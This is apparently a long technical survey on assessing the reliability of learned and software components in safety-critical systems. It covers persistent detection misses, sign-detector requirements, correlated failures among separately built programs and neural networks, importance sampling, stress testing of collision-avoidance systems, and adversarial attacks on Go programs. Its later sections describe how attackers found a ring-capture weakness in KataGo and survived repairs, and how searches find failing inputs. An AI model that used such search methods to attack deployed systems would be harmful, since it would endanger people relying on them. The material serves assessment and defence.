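Research on cars supports the claims that misses persist and that their duration matters. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car that a laser-based detector lost for three time steps and then found again. A tracking program that assumed independent misses, each with probability 0.05, would have cut its estimated probability that the car was still there from 0.999 to 0.11. With a model in which misses tend to persist, the estimate was 0.875. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tried.

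*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) varied detection frequency and gap length separately in a driving simulator. A simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light while the researchers hid that vehicle from it for intervals of different lengths. More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the car was detecting the vehicle about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even when it rarely detected the vehicle. In the highway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing sight of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, or four images at ten images a second, led to collisions in 27.3% of runs.

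Short gaps can still cause harm. In Piazzoni and colleagues' simulation of a pedestrian crossing the road, the car detected the pedestrian in every image but sometimes failed to recognise them as the same object as before. When this happened about half the time, the car could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The effect of clustering therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the detections.

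### The argument from best and worst cases

Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated time series, so the condition of independence is "not met". Pai keeps the binomial model, arguing that it serves only to define the requirements. Developers must then verify the component against those requirements on correlated data.

Pai's defence of the requirements themselves is less convincing. Pai reasons that a fixed network is at best always right and at worst always wrong, and that random behaviour lies between the two. Pai concludes that requirements derived from random behaviour should represent the worst that is tolerable, and that any network that meets them should also meet the safety target.

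But those two extremes have average miss rates of 0 and 1, and the per-image requirement already limits the average to at most 0.1. At a rate of 0.1, the network misses the sign in an average of 1.2 of the twelve images per approach. The system misses a sign only if the network misses it in at least seven images, which can happen in at most 1.2/7, or 17%, of approaches. The system reaches that 17% if the network's misses always come in sevens. If the network instead misses the sign in one or two images on every approach, the system never misses it.

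| Pattern of misses, all averaging 0.1 per image | Signs missed | Relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One or two on every approach | None | 0 |
| Independent images | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter |
| Glare on 1% of approaches | 1 in 100 | 50 times |
| All twelve images succeed or fail together | 1 in 10 | 500 times |
| Seven on some approaches, none on the rest | 1 in 6 | 860 times |

Independence is thus close to the best case for a network with this average. Meeting the per-image figure is not strictly necessary either. A network that missed the sign in exactly every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5, but it would always find the sign in six images out of twelve.

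Pai's list of ten requirements includes the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A component that passes that requirement on realistic sequences meets the target whatever pattern its errors follow. But the evidence then comes from the test on whole approaches, and the per-image figure is useful mainly for guiding the network's training.

Another requirement on the list would limit clustering only if it applied to every set of images. It allows at most 18.7% of the images in a set of twelve to be misses, which means at most two. If every set had to comply, the system could never miss a sign, but the network in the binomial calculation, with independent misses at a rate of 0.1, would break this rule on 11% of approaches. If only the average over many sets had to comply, the detector that fails in glare would pass easily.

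### False alarms and disturbed images

Pai considers only approaches where a sign is present, and says that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic. The fault tree's allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ covers both missed signs and false confirmations, so a calculation that assigns all of it to missed signs leaves none for false confirmations.

False alarms also have many more opportunities to occur. Suppose the network wrongly reported a sign in one image out of ten, independently. The probability of six such reports in a set of twelve images would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴. A ten-minute taxi at ten images a second contains 500 separate sets, so about one taxi in four would produce a false confirmation. Requiring fewer detections would reduce the number of missed signs but make false alarms more common. False alarms can be the more dangerous error for a system that brakes by itself. *Ergo,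 SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, notes that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but has no chance to counteract unnecessary braking.

Pai also sets no separate limit for disturbed images. The calculation assumes a working, stably mounted camera, and Pai suggests that later work could divide the permitted error of 0.124 between disturbed and ordinary images. The divided limit would still be an average, and disturbances are especially likely to cause clusters of errors. For example, a smear on the lens affects all twelve images from one approach, and probably those from the next.

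### What to measure

A regulator should first ask how many signs the system misses per approach, measured on recordings of whole approaches. Strigini and Littlewood's general rule is that a test run should be long enough for successive runs to be independent in real operation, and that the requirement should cover a whole phase of a mission rather than each cycle of the software. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) gives another reason to test whole runs, since some small errors in single images still led to failure of the whole system in camera-guided taxiing.

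Such a test is large but feasible. Supporting a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, or about 7,500 flights with two signs each. Repeated approaches to one sign on one afternoon would count for much less, for the same reason that images from one flight do.

The per-image test is not necessarily cheaper. Pai calculates its size from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of samples as

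n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated difference between the measured and true error rates, and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the developers need 26,393 independent images. If images from one approach were independent, 2,200 approaches would supply them. The detector that fails in glare would miss about 22 signs in those recordings, and the developers would overlook these misses if they reported only the average over images. If each approach provides little more information than one independent image, they need up to 26,393 approaches, which is more than the direct test of the target requires.

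The regulator also needs results for each condition that could make the detector miss the sign throughout an approach. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, proposes measuring the miss rate separately in each condition and weighting it by how often that condition occurs, using sources such as weather records. It also asks developers to justify how they extend results from single images to sequences. Errors caused by rain or snow might be independent from one image to the next, while those caused by a car's reflective paint would recur in every image. A few approaches in glare would be enough to expose the sign detector's problem, but only if someone had thought to test in glare.

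Finally, the developers should report how many of the twelve images the network missed on each approach, and how long the misses lasted. An approach with six misses counts as a success, but several such approaches would be a warning. Some road-vehicle projects already set limits of this kind. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* requires that in 99% of sequences of five images, the network misses no pedestrian in more than one image. It also permits a miss rate of 7% per image at close range. Even if errors were independent, a network with that rate would miss a pedestrian in more than one image in about 4% of sequences, which is above the 1% allowed, so the developers have to test both the rate per image and the misses per sequence.

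## Experiments on whether separately built versions fail together

A second copy of the sign detector's network would not help in glare, because it would miss the same signs. A different network, built by other engineers and trained on other images, might detect them. If two channels fail independently, each on one demand in a thousand, both fail together on only one in a million. Testers could then support the claim for each channel with about 3,000 failure-free demands, instead of testing the pair on about 3 million. In the 1980s, software engineers began testing whether separately built channels do fail independently.

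In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output. Some supporters expected this method to produce reliable systems from programs that nobody had tested very thoroughly.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions (such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. An earlier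 experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before they began.

The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Every finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set so that the acceptance test would not filter out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared them with a reference program that had already been run on several million. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. They estimated that a million such cases represented about twenty years of operation, assuming one unusual radar event every ten minutes.

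Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the worst was right on 99.03%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson's data scored 100.51 on their test for independence, where any score above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level.

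A shared teacher or classroom does not explain this, because programs from different universities also failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at the second point listed can then be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

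### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph argued that the experiment had not used the method properly. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only checked whether a program was fit for the experiment. The versions failed on average in 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, although Kelly may have picked difficult cases on purpose.

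Avizienis and Lyu said their results differed from Knight and Leveson's. In their study of six flight-control programs, only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected that this counts faults, while a voter compares outputs. Different faults in two programs can produce wrong outputs for the same input, and many of the faults behind the coincident failures in their own experiment looked unrelated. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that anyone had tested the six programs for independence.

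The critics also objected that the problem was too small, since its specification ran to 6 pages and their own ran to 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics' specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The objection to using students is fairer, but it applies to all the university experiments. The only evidence on whether professionals would do better is anecdotal. One participant with more than ten years' professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program written by a student with none.

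Replication is stronger evidence than any of these replies. A NASA-led group that included Kelly collected the same type of data on 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the launch problem combines many conditions with OR, and an OR masks a wrong intermediate value unless all the other values are false. Since every version receives the same inputs, their errors tend to become visible at the same moments, even if they arise independently. Bishop estimates that this alone could raise joint failures by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would make the launch problem something of a worst case. Masking can't be the whole explanation, because the NASA programs, which processed data from motion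 sensors, had little scope for it and still failed together. Two of them had different faults in the part that detects broken sensors, and both faults tended to show when a sensor's status changed.

### Difficulty that varies from one demand to the next

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independence is unlikely. They imagine the whole population of programs that competent teams might write for a specification. The difficulty of a demand x, written d(x) here, is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn at random from the population both fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

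P(both fail) = Σ d(x)² · Pr(x) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The average difficulty is also the average failure probability of a single program, so the first term is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise, two separately written programs fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate and make their mistakes entirely by chance.

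Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. The average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and squaring it gives 10⁻⁶. The true joint probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. If the first version fails, the demand must be hard, so the second version has a one in ten chance of failing too. A majority vote among three such versions fails with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, only 3.6 times better than a single version.

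Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they tried distributions that seemed plausible. In one of these, a single version failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and it took seventeen versions to get the failure probability of a majority vote below 10⁻⁹. Five would have been enough if versions failed independently. Voting can even do harm, because adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where more than half the population of versions fails.

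### Making the versions differ on purpose

Teams that merely work apart draw their programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods, so that each method has a difficulty function of its own. The variance in the formula then gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

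In the example above, suppose that 1% of demands are hard for each method but only a tenth of A's hard demands are also hard for B. The joint failure probability falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. If the two sets do not overlap, it falls to zero, which is lower than if the versions failed independently. Forced diversity therefore helps more when demands that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to allocate methods to versions for some systems that need only one working version. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that avoided conditions nobody can check in practice.

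Failures can also be negatively correlated. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs that never caused failures together, because one fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other a wrong 0. Other pairs in the same programs were strongly positively correlated, mostly because of gaps in the specification. Using different programming languages seemed to have little effect on the number of shared faults.

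Varying the input is a cheaper way to force a difference than varying the program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment that reran the launch-interceptor programs on a slightly altered input after each failure. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

Diversity also has drawbacks. Airbus put diverse software into its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

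### Neural networks that share their errors

Training a second network takes much less work than writing a second program, and developers can easily vary the data, the design or the random starting weights. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) varied all three at the University of Wuppertal. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or classify small colour photographs, and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 again means independence.

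If both networks have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is p + ρ(1 − p). The third column below shows this probability, calculated from their results.

| What the networks had in common | Correlation of errors | Chance that the second errs when the first does | The same chance under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same training data | 0.71 | 74% | 9% |
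| Letters, separate training data | 0.58 | 62% | 10% |
| Photographs, same training data | 0.74 | 81% | 28% |
| Photographs, separate training data | 0.65 | 77% | 34% |
| Digits, each network with its own viewing angle | 0.24 | about 43% | 25% |

Changing the networks' design or how their starting weights were chosen hardly affected the correlation between their failures. Separate training data lowered it somewhat. Different inputs lowered it most, in an experiment that gave each of five networks a view of three-dimensional handwritten digits from a different angle. This imitates separate sensors only loosely, since a camera and a radar differ in much more than viewpoint.

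Even there, the benefit depends on how the system combines the answers. At least one of the five networks was right on 97% of the digits, at least three on 82%, and all five on only 39%. A system that brakes when any one network detects a pedestrian needs only one to be right, as in the 97% figure, but it also brakes when any of the five gives a false alarm.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the letters by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation was almost 1 among the letters on which the networks were most confident, so a second network helped least there. Wrong labels may explain some of this, because they make two correct networks look wrong together. But the correlation was still between 0.25 and 0.45 in the most uncertain eighth of the letters, where wrong labels seem a less likely explanation.

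One experiment tried to make two networks fail independently by penalising them during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A severe penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but mainly by making the networks worse, as their average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

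These were small networks with error rates between about 9% and 34%, and nobody knows whether the correlations would be similar for networks that fail once in 10,000 inputs. Still, the figures show how demanding the requirement is. For small p, the chance that both channels fail is approximately

ρp + p²

If each channel fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴, two independent channels would both fail with probability 10⁻⁸. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to 10⁻⁶, so adding the second channel reduces the failure probability by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. With the correlation of 0.58 measured for separate training data, the factor would be 1.7.

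### Versions from language models

Language models make the original experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 language models, working through five coding tools, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance cases. These 48 programs were then tested on a million random cases. Twenty-seven never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

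In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle around three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) used 18,000 tasks that one language-model agent began and handed to another, and varied how much the two agents had in common. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this association. Once the models differed, using a different vendor as well made no significant further difference. The first agent's bad work may cause some of the second's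 failures, so agents that work in sequence are not quite redundant channels.

Older kinds of machine learning show the same pattern. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which McDonnell and colleagues tested different types of learner, including a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model, on network-intrusion and hospital data. The learners erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

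### Average benefit and one particular system

Voting did usually help on average. The table compares the average failure rate of three voting versions with that of a single version.

| Experiment | Average improvement from three voting versions |
|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson's programs | about 18 times |
| NASA motion-sensor programs, as Bishop reports them | 4 times |
| A later flight-control experiment, also in Bishop | 13 times |
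| Ron and colleagues' programs | 3 times |

Even these averages are unstable. For the NASA programs, the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a 30-fold improvement, while Bishop's factor of 4 comes from what he calls a statistically unbiased estimate. In Ron and colleagues' data, one bad program accounts for more than half of all the failures. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a voting group of three, but without the bad program the single-version mean would have been only 173. Much of the benefit was therefore protection against picking an unusually bad version. Littlewood and colleagues consider that a reasonable motive for using diversity, though the benefit is modest compared with what multiplying small probabilities would give.

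The average also describes few of the systems. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 68% of them never failed. The others failed 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times, so almost no group failed close to the mean of 131 times. A buyer would get either a group with no observed failures or one with the shared geometrical mistake, which voting did not remove. In the NASA experiment, between 60% and 80% of the groups masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about a tenth improved on a single version by 20% or less.

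Pairs in the 1986 data vary just as much. One Irvine program failed all 323 of the test cases that one Virginia program failed, but none of the 53 that another Virginia program failed. Popov and Strigini point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (1998) that the earlier models describe a randomly chosen pair "on average". A regulator, however, has to decide about two channels that already exist, whose failure regions may overlap completely, partly or not at all.

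Without information about that overlap, the bounds on the pair's failure rate are very wide. If each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, the pair may fail on anywhere from none to one in a thousand. Fitting a statistical model of the dependence may not narrow this range safely. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when such a model has the wrong form, more data can produce an increasingly precise estimate of the wrong value.

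Measuring the correlation directly does not save any testing either. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands, an assessor who claims a joint failure probability near 10⁻⁸ has to show that the correlation between their failures is no higher than about 10⁻⁴. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, this takes roughly 300 million independent demands, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the pair directly to show a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence takes about the same number.

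## Searches for the inputs on which a controller fails

Most random tests of a good component use inputs that it handles correctly. A search uses earlier results to choose the next test, with the aim of finding a failure in as few runs as possible. Its raw results do not give a failure rate, because it selects dangerous inputs regardless of how common they are.

### From found failures to a failure rate

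Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws n inputs from a distribution q(x) that favours suspected failures, and multiplies each failure by a weight, Pr(x)/q(x), which is small when the test over-represents that input. The estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · Pr(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where w(x) is again 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates average out to p, provided that q gives some probability to every failing input that can arise in service.

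Component B fails in one in ten leaks that happen while a sensor is missing. Only 1 real demand in 1,000 is such a leak, but suppose they make up half of 1,000 test demands. Each then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. B fails on about 50 of the 500, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is the true value. The standard error is about 14% of that. Random testing would need about 530,000 demands to be as precise.

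Suppose B also has a second weakness that nobody suspects: it always fails during a certain restart procedure. This procedure accounts for 1 demand in 5,000, so B's true failure rate is 0.0003. If the tester's distribution produces such a restart only once in 100,000 draws, about 99 tests in 100 will contain none, and their estimates will stay near 0.0001. In the remaining test, a single failure with a weight of 20 raises the estimate to about 0.02. Each of the hundred estimates is wrong by a factor of three or more, even though their average is correct.

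*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. The estimate can collapse even when the search finds many failures. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), estimates also become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions, as they may well in a neural network. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees generally need a limit on how large the weights can get, which again depends on coverage.

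There is also limited evidence that the method works at very low probabilities. In the numerical examples of *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), it gave accurate results for failure probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵. That range covers safety integrity levels 2 to 4 for protection systems, but the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ is ten thousand times below 10⁻⁵.

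### Rare failures of trained agents

Nearly every run of a reliable component passes, so the results give almost no indication of where to search for failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn by trial and error, which fail much more often early in training. The researchers used those early failures to train a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew a batch of starting conditions from the usual distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

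They tested the method on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The figures for the first failure are medians over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| What varied at the start | Shape of the track | Pose of the body |
| Failure | Hitting a wall | Falling over |
| Random runs to the first failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided runs to the first failure | 5 | 33 |
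| Random runs to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Guided runs for the same estimate | 750 | 15,000 |

The humanoid had trained for just under 300,000 runs. A random test of that length would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no failure, and developers often test for much less time than they train. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing found no failure in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36, while the guided test identified a version more than three times as reliable.

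The savings are much smaller for estimating a rate than for finding one failure (14-fold and 34-fold, against 198-fold and 3,100-fold), because an estimate has to cover all the important kinds of failure. To estimate the rate, the researchers drew starting conditions in proportion to Pr(x) · √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure. They prove that this is most efficient if the predictions are exact. If the outcome depends only on the start, f(x) is 0 or 1, the ideal test consists entirely of failures, and every weight equals p. Setting up that test would require already knowing where all the failures are.

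The search therefore depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. A simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, once found no failures in the humanoid although some existed. The researchers could check their estimates against 5 million random driving runs and 20 million random humanoid runs, but such a check is impractical for a component that fails once in a billion runs.

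In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that failures found in a simulator or a related system often do not occur in the real one. Their method uses a small number of real tests to correct the simulator's predictions before choosing the next real test. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a search for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of settings of a learned driving controller. Wherever one test passes and a neighbouring one fails, the search runs more tests between them to locate the boundary. For comparison, the researchers also tested all 1,152 combinations on their grid, which was possible only because the grid was small. The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of settings. This kind of search could still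 miss a small failure region surrounded by passing tests.

### Stress testing a collision-avoidance system

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the system looks up a score for each manoeuvre in a large table, which its designers computed from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The table is not a learned component, although researchers have compressed it into neural networks. But no engineer wrote its individual entries, just as no engineer writes a network's weights, and the system fails very rarely.

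Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched prototypes of ACAS X for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A search program controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from the system. It earned a large reward for a near-collision and otherwise lost more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed. Its score also included the logarithm of each step's probability, which favored likely sequences of events. Without that last term, such a search tends to find failures too unlikely to be useful. In a driving simulation, for example, it could always make an oncoming car swerve into one's lane at the last moment.

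The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters, given the same computing time, found none. The encounters started from dangerous positions and the search then made them worse, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In ordinary simulation of 75 million encounters, near-collisions occurred in about 3.6 per 10,000 encounters with ACAS X and 4.4 per 10,000 with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X replaces.

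The most useful result was probably a fault in encounters between three aircraft. The systems coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages. They were then all told to climb at the same rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. Other failures occurred only when a pilot manoeuvred hard against the instruction before obeying it, or climbed suddenly into another aircraft's path. Designers could guard against sudden manoeuvres by issuing warnings earlier, but pilots would then get more unnecessary warnings.

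*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ship control systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a commercial self-driving truck's planning software, which relies on rules and optimisation. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly all followed a single pattern and needed very unlikely errors. A second method, which learns to generate many different error sequences, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and much more likely. In four of the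 nine, the truck could not have braked in time whatever the planner did.

### When someone chooses the input

Both searches favour likely failures because chance decides what happens in service. If an attacker chooses the input instead, and R is the set of inputs that the attacker can produce, the average over the profile gives way to

worst case = the largest value of w(x) for any x in R

The worst-case failure rate over a set of inputs R is 1 if R contains even one failing input, and 0 if it contains none. Retraining that shrinks the failure region by 99% cuts the average failure rate a hundredfold if the inputs met in operation are spread evenly over that region, but it may leave the worst-case rate at 1.

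The attacker still has to find a failing input. A single blind attempt on the real plant succeeds with a probability of about p, but an attacker who has a copy of the network can search for a failing input beforehand. With p = 10⁻⁹, random trials would take a billion runs on average to find one. A search that reduced the number of runs by the same factor as on the humanoid would take about 320,000. Nobody knows whether the reduction would be that large for such a reliable component. Even so, a low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker who can search in private.

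A threat model states what an attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and how many attempts the attacker gets. In a plant, the attacker might change the scene in front of a camera, the signal from one pressure sensor, or the movements of another aircraft. The attacker's knowledge can range from a general idea of the design to a complete copy of the network's parameters. A claim that a component resists attack means very little without a threat model, because an attacker with unlimited access can defeat any component.

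A threat model can also assume an attacker with too much power. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) discusses another team's attack from about the same time, which made a Go program play poorly by adding two specially chosen moves to the board. The paper argues that an attacker who can force the program to make a particular move could simply make it resign. Similarly, someone who can already send commands to a plant's valves does not need to fool its controller. A learned component adds most to the danger when an attacker can influence its inputs but cannot directly control its outputs.

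### A strong Go program that loses to weak opponents

Wang and colleagues trained programs to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by playing legal moves against it. During training, each attacker could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but it could not see the network's parameters.

Training the best attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet the attacker lost to amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home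 computer, the attacker still won 72% of games.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games. People have since beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, though KataGo had been in public use against ordinary opponents since 2019.

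KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then hardly ever won, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more ambitious repairs. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to resist it. In another, they built a Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

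| Repair | Look-ahead steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| More training of the same kind, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make some attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program looked ahead 4,096 steps. But the attacker had needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but the defence worked poorly even against other attacks with rings, which a human novice can learn to avoid. They still think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work.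 Attacks are also taking less computing to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to search for weaknesses in game-playing agents without training an attacker.

### From the board to the plant

These experiments show that a program can perform excellently on average and still fail in a way that an amateur would avoid. They also weaken the case for using diverse programs, because programs from different developers shared the weakness. A regulator should therefore give little credit to a developer who shows only that a repaired network now withstands the attacks that exposed its faults.

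The Go results don't show how easily anyone could attack a plant. A Go opponent chooses every second move, can lose a thousand times without consequence and isn't limited by physics. In a plant, a tank of liquid changes slowly, an operator may notice odd readings, and a separate protection system may shut the process down. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easy to defend, with few legal moves and a program already far better than any human. A camera on an aircraft receives far more varied inputs than a Go program does.

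The closer evidence on altered sensor readings comes mainly from vehicles and aircraft. In the simulated attacks on laser sensors mentioned earlier, hiding the vehicle ahead for less than half a second sometimes caused a collision. Warner and colleagues' truck tests drew sensor errors from a distribution meant to represent the worst sensor the specification allowed, and the search still found collisions that the planner could have avoided. Surveillance errors can mislead a collision-avoidance system even without an attacker. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) cites FAA guidance that such a system may briefly track its own aircraft as a threat and issue a false instruction.

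Neither the truck's planner nor the logic of ACAS X is a learned component. Searches on camera-guided taxiing provide more direct evidence, because a network helps steer the aircraft. The tests on trucks and aircraft show that wrong readings can cause physical failures. Only tests on a particular learned controller can show how much access an attacker would need to make it fail this way.

### Whether such inputs would ever occur

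Developers can object that a search finds bizarre inputs that will never occur in service. This objection is fair for failures that happen by chance, and the ACAS X team accepted it for several of the encounters in which a pilot flew in ways pilots almost never do. Redesigning a system around every such case could make it perform worse in common ones.

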